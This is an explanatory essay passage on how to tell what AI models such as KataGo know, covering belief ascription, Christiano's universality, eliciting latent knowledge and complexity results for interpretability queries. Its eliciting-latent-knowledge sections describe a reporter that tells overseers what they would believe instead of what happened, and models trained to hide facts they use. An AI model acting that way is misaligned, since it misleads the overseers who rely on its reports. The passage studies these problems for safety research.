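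Other commenters preferred tests that did not involve explanations. One suggested asking contestants to predict the program's every move and grading them with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. A perfect predictor scores zero, but so does a second copy of the program. The commenter therefore considered a ban on copies, on tracing the code by hand and eventually on all automation. Contestants would then have to match every move using only their own brains, which the commenter compared to copying everything Michael Jordan does on a basketball court rather than just playing as well as him. Even a contestant who matched every move might not be able to explain any of them.

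Another possible test is whether a person can play an even game against the program. Filan thought a person could plausibly do this without knowing everything the program knows, since two players can be equally strong for different reasons. For example, an opponent as strong as KataGo might defend large rings of stones perfectly but be worse at something else. A person who did know everything the program knows could also fail the test, because the program can do far more computation during a game.

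Filan had said that a successful contestant should be able to rewrite the program from scratch without copying its numbers. But anyone can train a new network without understanding the old one, so another commenter proposed that neither the contestant nor the new program should be allowed to do any training. Requiring the two programs to play alike is also a problem. Training starts from random numbers, and one commenter pointed out that a similar program with a different random start would play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. To reproduce the original's choices exactly, a contestant might have to copy accidents of its training that understanding the program would not reveal.

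The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the challenge had a realistic target. He suggested that Filan restate it without the word "know", because under some meanings of the word the challenge seemed "wildly unmanageable", like converting an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of statements. Filan replied that the statements should cover all the instincts, but could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He was not sure that the target was realistic, and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years of work. Ngo answered that by requiring all the instincts, Filan was in effect asking people to revive the older kind of AI, such as MYCIN. Filan said that the challenge would need a "massive heroic effort", but that such efforts sometimes work.

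A program's knowledge might take an enormous number of statements to write down, with no shorter way to put them. One commenter imagined that part of this knowledge was a sum of 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by a number that happens to be good for predicting the winner. The commenter's even clearer example was chess endgame tables, which list the result under perfect play of every position with only a few pieces left. Computers build these tables by working backwards from finished games. The method is easy to understand, but it is unclear what it would mean to understand the table itself.

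Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that endgame tables are a fairly straightforward case if the goal is the lazy one. A table may be too big for anyone to take in, but a person can read each entry, such as "position X is a win for white". The same reply helps with Ngo's athlete, because a coach who wants to know why the athlete stepped left does not need a complete list of the athlete's instincts.

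I think Christiano's reply deals with the size of the table but leaves two difficulties for KataGo. First, the entries in an endgame table are already about chess positions and results, but someone would have to work out which statements about Go correspond to KataGo's activations. Second, "White wins" explains little. A player who asks why White wins can get the winning moves from the table, with a reply to every defence, but there may be no general principle behind them.

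Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, thought Nisan's question-answering system was basically what Christiano was aiming for in his work on "universality". He added that the user would probably still need to be able to ask a relevant question.

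## Ascribing beliefs to a model by questioning it

Nisan's question-answering system would have to report what a Go program believes about a position, so someone must first decide which beliefs the program has. An **ascription** is a rule for assigning beliefs to a system based on its behaviour or its internals. Computer scientists and philosophers proposed such rules for machines decades before KataGo.

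### Thermostats and lecterns

John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that we may say a machine believes something if saying so gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest example was a thermostat. Its only possible beliefs are that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its only goal is that the room should be OK.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. Ascribing beliefs is more useful with a large program, such as one that shares a computer among many users. If the program refuses to run someone's job, a technician might guess that it believes the user has exhausted his quota, or that the job needs an unavailable resource. The technician can often check such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. Even someone with a complete listing of the program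 might prefer to talk about its beliefs, because simulating the program could be a billion times too slow.

McCarthy defined belief through criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of its members and change sensibly as the machine observes things. It should also make the machine's actions reasonable, given its goals. It should include any statements the machine makes, unless we also ascribe to the machine a goal that involves lying. Smaller sets are better, so we ascribe no beliefs to a stone. Several sets might meet these criteria, and McCarthy counted a machine as believing something only if every reasonably good set includes it.

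In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the "intentional stance", in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would later lose it a rook. In Dennett's view, a system believes something if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour and the most predictive interpretation includes that belief, with no further requirement.

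This seems to count too many things as having beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose its beliefs to fit. KataGo is different because we can predict its next move far better by assuming that it wants to win than by working through its weights by hand.

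### Behaviour that fits several ascriptions

When KataGo loses a large ring of stones to the cyclic attack, its moves fit three explanations: it believed the ring was safe, it knew about the danger and wanted to lose the stones, or it knew about the danger and blundered. The first seems most natural because we assume that KataGo wants to win and acts sensibly on what it believes, but its moves alone do not establish either assumption. A high estimate of its chance of winning would support the first explanation, but only if that estimate expresses what KataGo believes.

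McCarthy expected such ambiguity to be rare in practice. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a coded message. The solver never proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short.

Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations of a system might be about equally good, but he thought this hardly mattered for people because complicated systems fit few surroundings. An engineer could connect a thermostat's mechanism to a water tank or a train, and the state that had meant "too cold" would then be about the water level or the speed. A device that could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel would be much harder to reuse for another job, so fewer interpretations would fit it. KataGo's skill is very complicated, but its only connection to the world is a Go board, so Dennett's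 argument about people may not apply to it.

An example from Dennett also gives a reason for caution when we ask a language model what it believes. A customer orders baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer could name a number, but it would be more precise than anything he had wanted. Similarly, if someone asks a language model for the probability, as a percentage, that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique, the model will produce a number whether or not it had a belief that precise.

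### Christiano's universality

Some proposals for supervising powerful AI systems rely on large teams of people, or on debates between AI systems with a human judge. These proposals may fail if the supervised system can reason in ways that the team or the debate cannot follow. Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define what it would take to follow that reasoning. Christiano compared the beliefs of the system and its supervisors, rather than their knowledge, because he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief".

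The question-answering system, A, might be a debate, and the computation under study, C, might be KataGo. Christiano finds out what A believes by asking it. If he asks whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two and A answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", he takes that to be its belief. He acknowledges that this method would fail for a native Spanish speaker questioned in English, or for anyone who answers dishonestly, but it suits people who plan to rely on A's answers.

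C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the value of a pawn. We could also assume that it is trying to play like a human, and conclude that it has beliefs about what humans would do. Christiano requires A to compete with all of these beliefs, and doesn't try to decide which of them the program really has.

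Another method is to examine how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given 113327, which is prime, and would have output 0 if 113327 had been composite (a product of smaller numbers). We might then say C knows 113327 is prime. This resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition, except that 113327 could not have been composite. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could make such reasoning precise.

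A crude program that outputs 0 for multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and 1 for everything else illustrates the difficulty. It correctly outputs 1 for the prime 113327, but it also outputs 1 for 113323, which is 7 × 16189. Whether it would have output 0 if 113327 had been composite depends on which factors we imagine 113327 having, and it can't have any other than 1 and itself.

### The definition of dominance

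Christiano also needed to define what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another. Requiring greater accuracy about everything would be too strict. Suppose someone thinks the capital of Mozambique could be Maputo, Beira or the inland city of Nampula, and then learns that it is a port. This information is true and useful, but it also makes them more confident in the wrong answer, Beira.

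Christiano's definition therefore asks whose estimates an observer would trust. Let E₁[X] and E₂[X] be the values that two sets of beliefs lead us to expect for some quantity X, and let E stand for the observer's own expectations. E₁ **dominates** E₂, from the observer's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets, they still expect E₁ to be right on average.

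For example, let X be 1 if Black wins a certain Go position under perfect play and 0 if White does. The observer learns that A's estimate is 0.7 and that the estimate ascribed to KataGo is 0.2. If A dominates KataGo, the observer should ignore KataGo's estimate and settle on 0.7. An observer who would settle on 0.5 thinks KataGo's estimate reflects something that A's does not.

A must dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method would ascribe to C. No single A can do this for every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than C. He calls a family of systems **ascription universal** if it succeeds for every C. A may also use C as a hint. For example, if C is a neural network, the debaters could share its weights and activations.

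In Filan's Go challenge, such a system could serve as the question-answering system that Nisan proposed. A contestant would expect its answers to take account of everything anyone could reasonably say KataGo believes. This expectation could still be wrong, because dominance depends on whom the observer trusts. Dominance also varies between observers. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. He hoped to remove this dependence with a better definition, probably by specifying what makes a belief justified, but he saw no immediate way to do that.

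### What counts as a reasonable ascription

*Towards formalizing universality* does not formally define "reasonable." Christiano's guideline is that the ascription should not do the "hard work" itself. For example, if someone ran KataGo on a position and ascribed the result to a nearby rock, the ascription would do all the work.

Other cases are less clear. Christiano imagines a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people called Alice and Bob inside. The program might have many beliefs about Alice and Bob, but someone would first have to pick them out from the atoms, and the definition sets no limit on how much of this work is allowed. Flint's readers ran into the same problem when they tried to include the effort of extraction in a definition of knowledge.

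The choice also affects McCarthy's and Christiano's accounts in opposite ways. McCarthy's machine believes only what all the good ascriptions agree on, so allowing more ascriptions can only reduce its beliefs. Christiano's A has to compete with every ascription, so its task can only get harder as more are allowed. He still wanted to allow a wide range, because he expected the crazier ascriptions to be easier to beat.

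### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's method for finding A's beliefs works only if A answers honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to answer honestly when people cannot check its answers. Latent knowledge is what a model appears to have worked out internally but does not state in its output.

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the **predictor**, takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. But many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video would still look good,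 but the predictor could hardly have produced it without working out what would happen to the camera.

More cameras might help, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather question the predictor by adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases, where a weaker AI operates the vault and they are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated cases.

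Training could produce either of two reporters. A **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. A **human simulator** uses only the plan and the video, including the predicted part, and gives the answer a person would reach from them. The table shows their answers to the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
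|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and hangs a crooked photograph of it in front of the camera | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes | None, because people cannot tell what happened |

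Both reporters answer every labelled case correctly, so the labels give no reason to prefer the honest one, the direct translator. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. If a person missed a fake diamond in a training case and answered "yes", training would penalise the direct translator for answering "no" and reward the human simulator for copying the mistake.

Asking for explanations instead of answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would not remove the problem. If people judge the explanations during training, a reporter can learn to give explanations that people find convincing.

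Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. Their argument therefore shows that training on easy questions could produce a human simulator, not that it usually does. They thought such training might well produce a direct translator, since the predictor already models the situation.

### Mismatched ontologies

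The direct translator also needs a way to translate, because the predictor's **ontology**, the set of objects and categories it uses to represent the world, may differ from ours. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each position (x, y, z). The reporter can translate by searching the positions for the diamond and checking which of the three categories its location falls under.

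That translation is easy because the predictor has a category for diamonds. If it recorded only the positions of atoms, the reporter would need a rule for which arrangements of carbon count as a diamond, and another for when a recut diamond is still the same one. People have never had to state such rules exactly, and several different rules might fit the examples from simple cases. KataGo presents a similar problem. Go players divide the board into groups of stones that are alive or dead, but KataGo may track something that matches these categories only in ordinary positions.

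### Attempts since 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) helped explain the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they proved that no training method based only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

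They count an answer y to a question about Y as honest if the system considers no other answer more probable, given its observations o:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ

Here Pr stands for the system's own probabilities, so an honest answer can be false. A football referee who repeats a mistaken offside call from a normally reliable linesman is honest but wrong. Friedl and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. This suggests we could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

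Questioning a model is less reliable when people cannot check its answers. Suppose we train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts, all of which are correct. The system could learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two approaches give different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data included no such code. If the training method does not favour one system over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. The problem is worse if the engineer's verdicts in training include mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because any system that learns to match the verdicts perfectly will also learn the mistakes.

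The first result does not show how likely the bad outcome is, and in practice training might usually favour honest systems. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals as well as its answers. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so mismatched ontologies would be a further difficulty.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to avoid training on human approval altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose labelling most training text as something a particular person said. Statements of fact would have a separate form, reserved for statements such as direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. We could then ask the system whether the diamond is on the pedestal, rather than what a person would say about it. But they give only requirements for the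 labelling, not a finished algorithm, and the approach depends on the system learning what the factual form means.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) accepts that models learn to satisfy whoever evaluates them. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and then, when the model is used, asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model must infer from its experience with weaker evaluators what an ideal one would want, and people may be unable to check whether it is right.

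Other work tests ways of getting at information that a model withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They found that one of the best ways to expose the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) judged the existing test models inadequate and trained others that more persistently withhold the flaws they find in computer code. By late 2026, researchers were still improving the tests, and nobody had a general solution.

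### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover methods that use a model's internals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that these methods should find out more than which concepts are active in a model. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to what it represents, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from wanting one.

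Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system, which would take the details of a model's computation and list the model's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests logging only the active or most important attitudes. He would also like the log to include the system's reasons for each attitude, which would answer many explanation requests directly.

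The idea goes back to a debate about interpreting people. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the person. Researchers who study a neural network can have nearly all the information that Lewis allowed, but they still need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two main approaches. One starts from what a state carries information about, as Dretske did, and the other from how the system uses the state. Neither seems to be enough alone.

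Researchers combined the two approaches on a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the network's activations, to tell whether a black piece was on a particular square. When they altered the activations to indicate a white piece there, the network's moves better suited a board with a white piece on that square. This is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose its moves.

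Chalmers discusses the objection that a model's internals may not determine what its beliefs are about. Many philosophers accept Hilary Putnam's argument that this depends partly on a thinker's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. People there who say "water" mean that substance, even if their minds work just like ours. Dennett's thermostat raises the same problem, since its mechanism could equally well control a water tank. Chalmers replies that an interpreter can take the surroundings into account, or use a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which works on both planets. The first reply seems sufficient for KataGo, because we know its input is a Go board.

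A more practical difficulty is that researchers need the right answers to train a probe. They had these answers for Othello, where anyone can see which pieces are on the board. For Go positions that KataGo evaluates more accurately than any person, they would have to use human judgements or KataGo's estimates as labels. Like the human simulator in the vault, a probe trained on human judgements could end up detecting what a strong player would think of the position.

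## What an explanation request asks and what it costs to answer

Researchers ask for explanations because nobody has a usable definition of knowledge, but there is no agreed definition of explanation either. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that people can explain a computer's behaviour by its hardware, the mathematics it performs or its goals, and regards all three as legitimate. Which one is useful depends on who is asking. For a system that assesses loan applications, a bank teller needs to know what inputs such as income stand for, while an engineer needs to know which internal variables to change.

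### Explanation as deduction

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic definition of explanation in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim. On this view, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the situation. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this deduction explains its length.

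The standard counterexample to Hempel's definition uses the same flagpole. Given the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, we can deduce equally well that the pole is 10 metres high, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. The definition counts both deductions as explanations. Aristotle's example of the planets shows the same asymmetry.

The definition is also too easy to satisfy for a neural network. KataGo's weights, the board position and the rules of arithmetic together entail the network's estimate of who will win. A printout of the calculation would therefore count as a complete explanation of the estimate, but it wouldn't help anyone meet Filan's challenge.

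### Why this rather than that

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why question has three parts. The **topic** is the fact to be explained, the **contrast class** is the topic together with the alternatives the asker has in mind, and the **relevance relation** determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. According to Miller's summary in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the asker assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false.

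The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". The philosopher Alan Garfinkel noted that this explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything.

Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to deal with the flagpole problem. In his story, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. If someone asks about the builder's purpose, the shadow does help explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen set no limits on what could count as relevant. An astrologer could pick a relevance relation under which the position of Mars explains why somebody lost their job.

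Contrasts are still useful because they greatly reduce what an explanation has to include. Peter Lipton proposed that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should give a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller gives the example of a barn that burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen was also a cause, but other barns contain oxygen and don't burn, so the cigarette is a better explanation. A contrast likewise reduces how much we have to include when explaining the output of a network in which millions of weights contribute to every output.

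The contrast can also determine which piece of knowledge an explanation request tests. To explain why a language model answered "Maputo" rather than "Beira", we need to find what distinguishes Mozambique's capital from its other cities. If the contrast is instead with "Lilongwe", the capital of Malawi, we need to find what distinguishes Mozambique from Malawi.

### Two questions about one Go move

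In Shin's first handicap game against KataGo, KataGo played its second move three spaces from his corner stone. A human would usually approach the stone differently. The question "Why did KataGo play there?" could mean two things.

One explanation request is why KataGo played a particular move rather than the usual approach in the same position. Miller calls this an alternative question, because it compares what happened with something that did not. The handicap alone cannot explain the choice, since it was the same for both moves. A good answer would identify something that favoured one move over the other, such as a continuation in KataGo's search that lowered its estimate for the usual approach.

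The other question is why KataGo played there in this game but made the usual approach in another. This is a congruent question, which compares two things that both happened. If the other game had no handicap, the handicap may well explain why the moves differed. Researchers could test this by giving KataGo the same corner with and without Shin's extra stones.

"Because of the handicap" could therefore be a good answer to the congruent question but a poor answer to the alternative question. Someone who judges the explanation without knowing which question it answers could wrongly accept or reject it.

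### Explanation by intervention

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) connects explanation with what would happen if someone changed something. The height of a flagpole helps explain the length of its shadow because sawing the pole in half would halve the shadow. Shining a lamp on the end of the shadow would shorten it without affecting the pole.

The change has to be an **intervention**, meaning it affects the outcome only through the thing we change. For Woodward, an explanation is better if it correctly answers more questions about what would happen under different interventions. This fits the earlier argument that explanations of a model should cover new cases.

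Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because researchers can change a single activation. But the definition does not specify what to change. KataGo's move could change if researchers altered a stone, an activation or a weight, so a correct explanation could cite any of the three, though a Go player would probably want the one about the stone.

### Three queries with exact answers

Computer scientists have turned some of these ideas into precise questions about **classifiers**, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) wanted to test the common claim that some kinds of model are more interpretable than others. Interpretability had no agreed definition, so they compared how hard it is to answer questions about each kind of model.

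One example is a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that deleting two formulas and improving the motivation would be enough to get the paper accepted. The editor could also say that the program rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only one in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal.

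We can work out all three kinds of answer by hand for a small classifier that judges whether a group of Black's stones is safe. It has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- x₁: the group has two eyes, which are separate enclosed spaces that make it impossible to capture
- x₂: the group is one move away from joining a safe group
- x₃: it is Black's turn

The output is "safe" if 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2, and "unsafe" otherwise. So the group is safe if it has two eyes, or if it can join a safe group and Black moves next. Suppose all three inputs are 1. The total is then 4, so the output is "safe".

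- **Minimum sufficient reason:** the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever the others are. Two eyes alone bring the total to 2, so the answer is x₁. The pair x₂ and x₃ also guarantees "safe", but it is a larger set.
- **Minimum change required:** the smallest number of inputs we must change to get a different output. Changing x₁ alone leaves a total of 2, and changing either of the others alone leaves 3, so one change is not enough. Changing x₁ and x₂ leaves 1, which gives "unsafe", so the answer is two.
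- **Counting completions:** the number of ways to fill in unspecified inputs that give the same output. If we specify only that x₂ is 1, there are four ways to fill in x₁ and x₃. The totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so three of the four give "safe".

A sufficient reason is close to Hempel's idea of explanation, because the output follows from it, while a minimum change is closer to Woodward's. The two can differ, because removing a sufficient reason does not always change the output. For example, two eyes are enough to make this group safe, but it would still be safe without them because Black could connect it to the other group.

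The two queries are also connected in general, because any change that flips the output must alter at least one input in every sufficient reason. Here it must alter x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses this connection to find explanations.

### The cost of an answer

With three inputs there are only eight cases to check. With 300 there are 2³⁰⁰, so what matters is whether a method can avoid checking them all. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query is an easier type of problem for that class. They compared three classes:

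- A decision diagram examines one input at a time, and each value determines which input it examines next. Decision trees are a simple kind.
- A perceptron is a single unit that adds up weighted inputs, like the Go classifier.
- A multilayer network has several layers of such units.

Problems in P can be solved fast, meaning in polynomial time. For problems in NP, someone with the right evidence can check a "yes" answer quickly. For example, one run of a network can confirm that changing two particular inputs flips its output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. For problems in coNP, it is the "no" answers that can be checked quickly with the right evidence. Σ₂ᵖ covers questions about whether some choice works in every case, which most experts believe are harder still. Problems in #P ask for the number of solutions.

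| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Changing a perceptron's most influential inputs first flips its output with the fewest changes. In the Go classifier, changing x₁ lowers the total from 4 to 2, and changing x₂ then lowers it to 1. For a decision diagram, a program can work backwards from the possible outputs, recording at each step the fewest input changes needed to reach the other output. A multilayer network can represent any logical formula, so a method that always answered these queries quickly for such networks would also solve logic problems that have no known fast method.

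The results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than decision diagrams and perceptrons, but they don't rank those two against each other. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often recommend because they are easy to read. Counting completions is easy for trees and hard for perceptrons, although a program can quickly compute a close approximation for a perceptron.

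Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks, using a finer theory that measures how difficulty depends on particular features of a problem, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. They proved that, under some technical assumptions, the minimum change query is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

The results on checking explanations matter most for explanation requests, because someone has to judge the answer. Suppose a reporter explains that KataGo evaluated a group as safe because of 20 particular stones. A single board with the same 20 stones and a different evaluation would refute this. Confirming it could require showing that no such board exists, and unless NP and coNP are equal, some correct reasons have no short proof.

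### Queries about internal circuits

Researchers can also ask which parts of a network produce an output. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies queries about **circuits**, which are subsets of a network's units. A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output with all other units switched off. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it only has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for every input.

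The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues had already argued in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) that basic queries of this kind are infeasible to answer even approximately. They also strengthened one of Barceló's results by proving that small sufficient reasons are hard to find even in a network with a single layer between input and output.

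Some less ambitious queries are easy to answer. We can quickly find units that respond strongly to every prompt in one set and weakly to every prompt in another, such as prompts about Mozambique and prompts about Malawi. We can also find a sufficient circuit and one unit it needs by switching off units one at a time until the output changes. This takes at most one run per unit, but the circuit may contain many other units that do nothing useful.

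Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of a well-known method that goes through components one by one and removes those whose removal has little effect. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it suits the easier problem. The difference between one input and every input may also explain why some circuits match a model on test examples but not on other inputs.

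Other researchers have extended this work to more kinds of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies groups of models that produce a joint answer, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies models that add up separate contributions from their inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Hard in theory and hard in practice

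These results concern the worst case. If P and NP are different, no method can answer an NP-complete query quickly for every network, but one might still do so for most networks people train. The results also describe how difficulty grows with network size, so they cannot strictly classify a query about KataGo's one fixed network as hard, just as similar results cannot classify perfect play on a standard chess board as hard.

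Programs called SAT solvers can often solve large logic problems that are NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating queries about a single input into such problems, although this won't work for queries that cover all inputs unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP. They also consider whether training produces networks whose structure makes the queries easier to answer. They think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour.

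An approximate answer may be good enough. If a proposed sufficient reason fails for 1 per cent of the ways to fill in the other inputs, 300 random tests have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. Random tests are much less likely to find rarer failures. For example, a random arrangement of Go stones is very unlikely to contain the kind of large ring that defeats KataGo.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

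Until October 2026, computer scientists often relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP to estimate how long hard problems take. The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** was about 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, the hypothesis was that there is some constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps times a fixed power of the formula's length.

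OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which is eventually faster than 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0 because √log n keeps growing. According to Enter's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the algorithm also counts solutions but does not settle whether P equals NP, because it does not run in polynomial time.

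*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis. At least one of them, for Cluster Editing, has since proved false. Cluster Editing is the problem of sorting a network into separate, fully connected clusters by adding or removing at most k links. Researchers had used the hypothesis to rule out an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one.

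The results in the table do not depend on the hypothesis. Barceló and colleagues proved that the minimum change query is hard for neural networks by showing that it can encode Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing a few points in a graph that together touch every link. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among the problems that the refutation makes subexponential, but Vertex Cover is still NP-complete. According to the same paper, some other problems do not obviously benefit, because translating them into 3-SAT in the natural way takes about n log n variables, which cancels out the speedup. The same could be true of a query about a neural network.

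Some of the results on circuits assume FPT ≠ W[1], which says roughly that certain problems stay hard even when a chosen feature, such as the size of the solution, is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this assumption, so the refutation of that hypothesis removes one argument for the assumption but does not disprove it. Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on a weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT, which would rule out a running time such as 2 to the power n⁰·⁹.

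The refutation has not made explanation queries any faster to answer in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type save no time on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

### What an exact answer reveals

Even if we could answer all these queries instantly, the answers about inputs would describe what a model computes but not how. We could write the Go classifier as a formula, a decision tree or a table of eight cases, and each version would have the same sufficient reasons, minimum changes and counts. We therefore could not use these answers to tell Evans's speaker who memorised a hundred sentences from the one who learned twenty words. A circuit query depends on a network's internals, but it returns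 only a set of units, not what they represent.

Exact answers can also depend on inputs that never occur. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. It predicts that a certain married salesman does, and the exact reason includes both that he is married and that he is a husband. Being a husband implies being married, but the query also covers unmarried husbands, who cannot exist. Yu and colleagues shorten the explanation with rules extracted from the data, such as "husbands are married." For KataGo, an exact query over every arrangement of stones would mostly cover illegal boards, on which captured stones are still in place.

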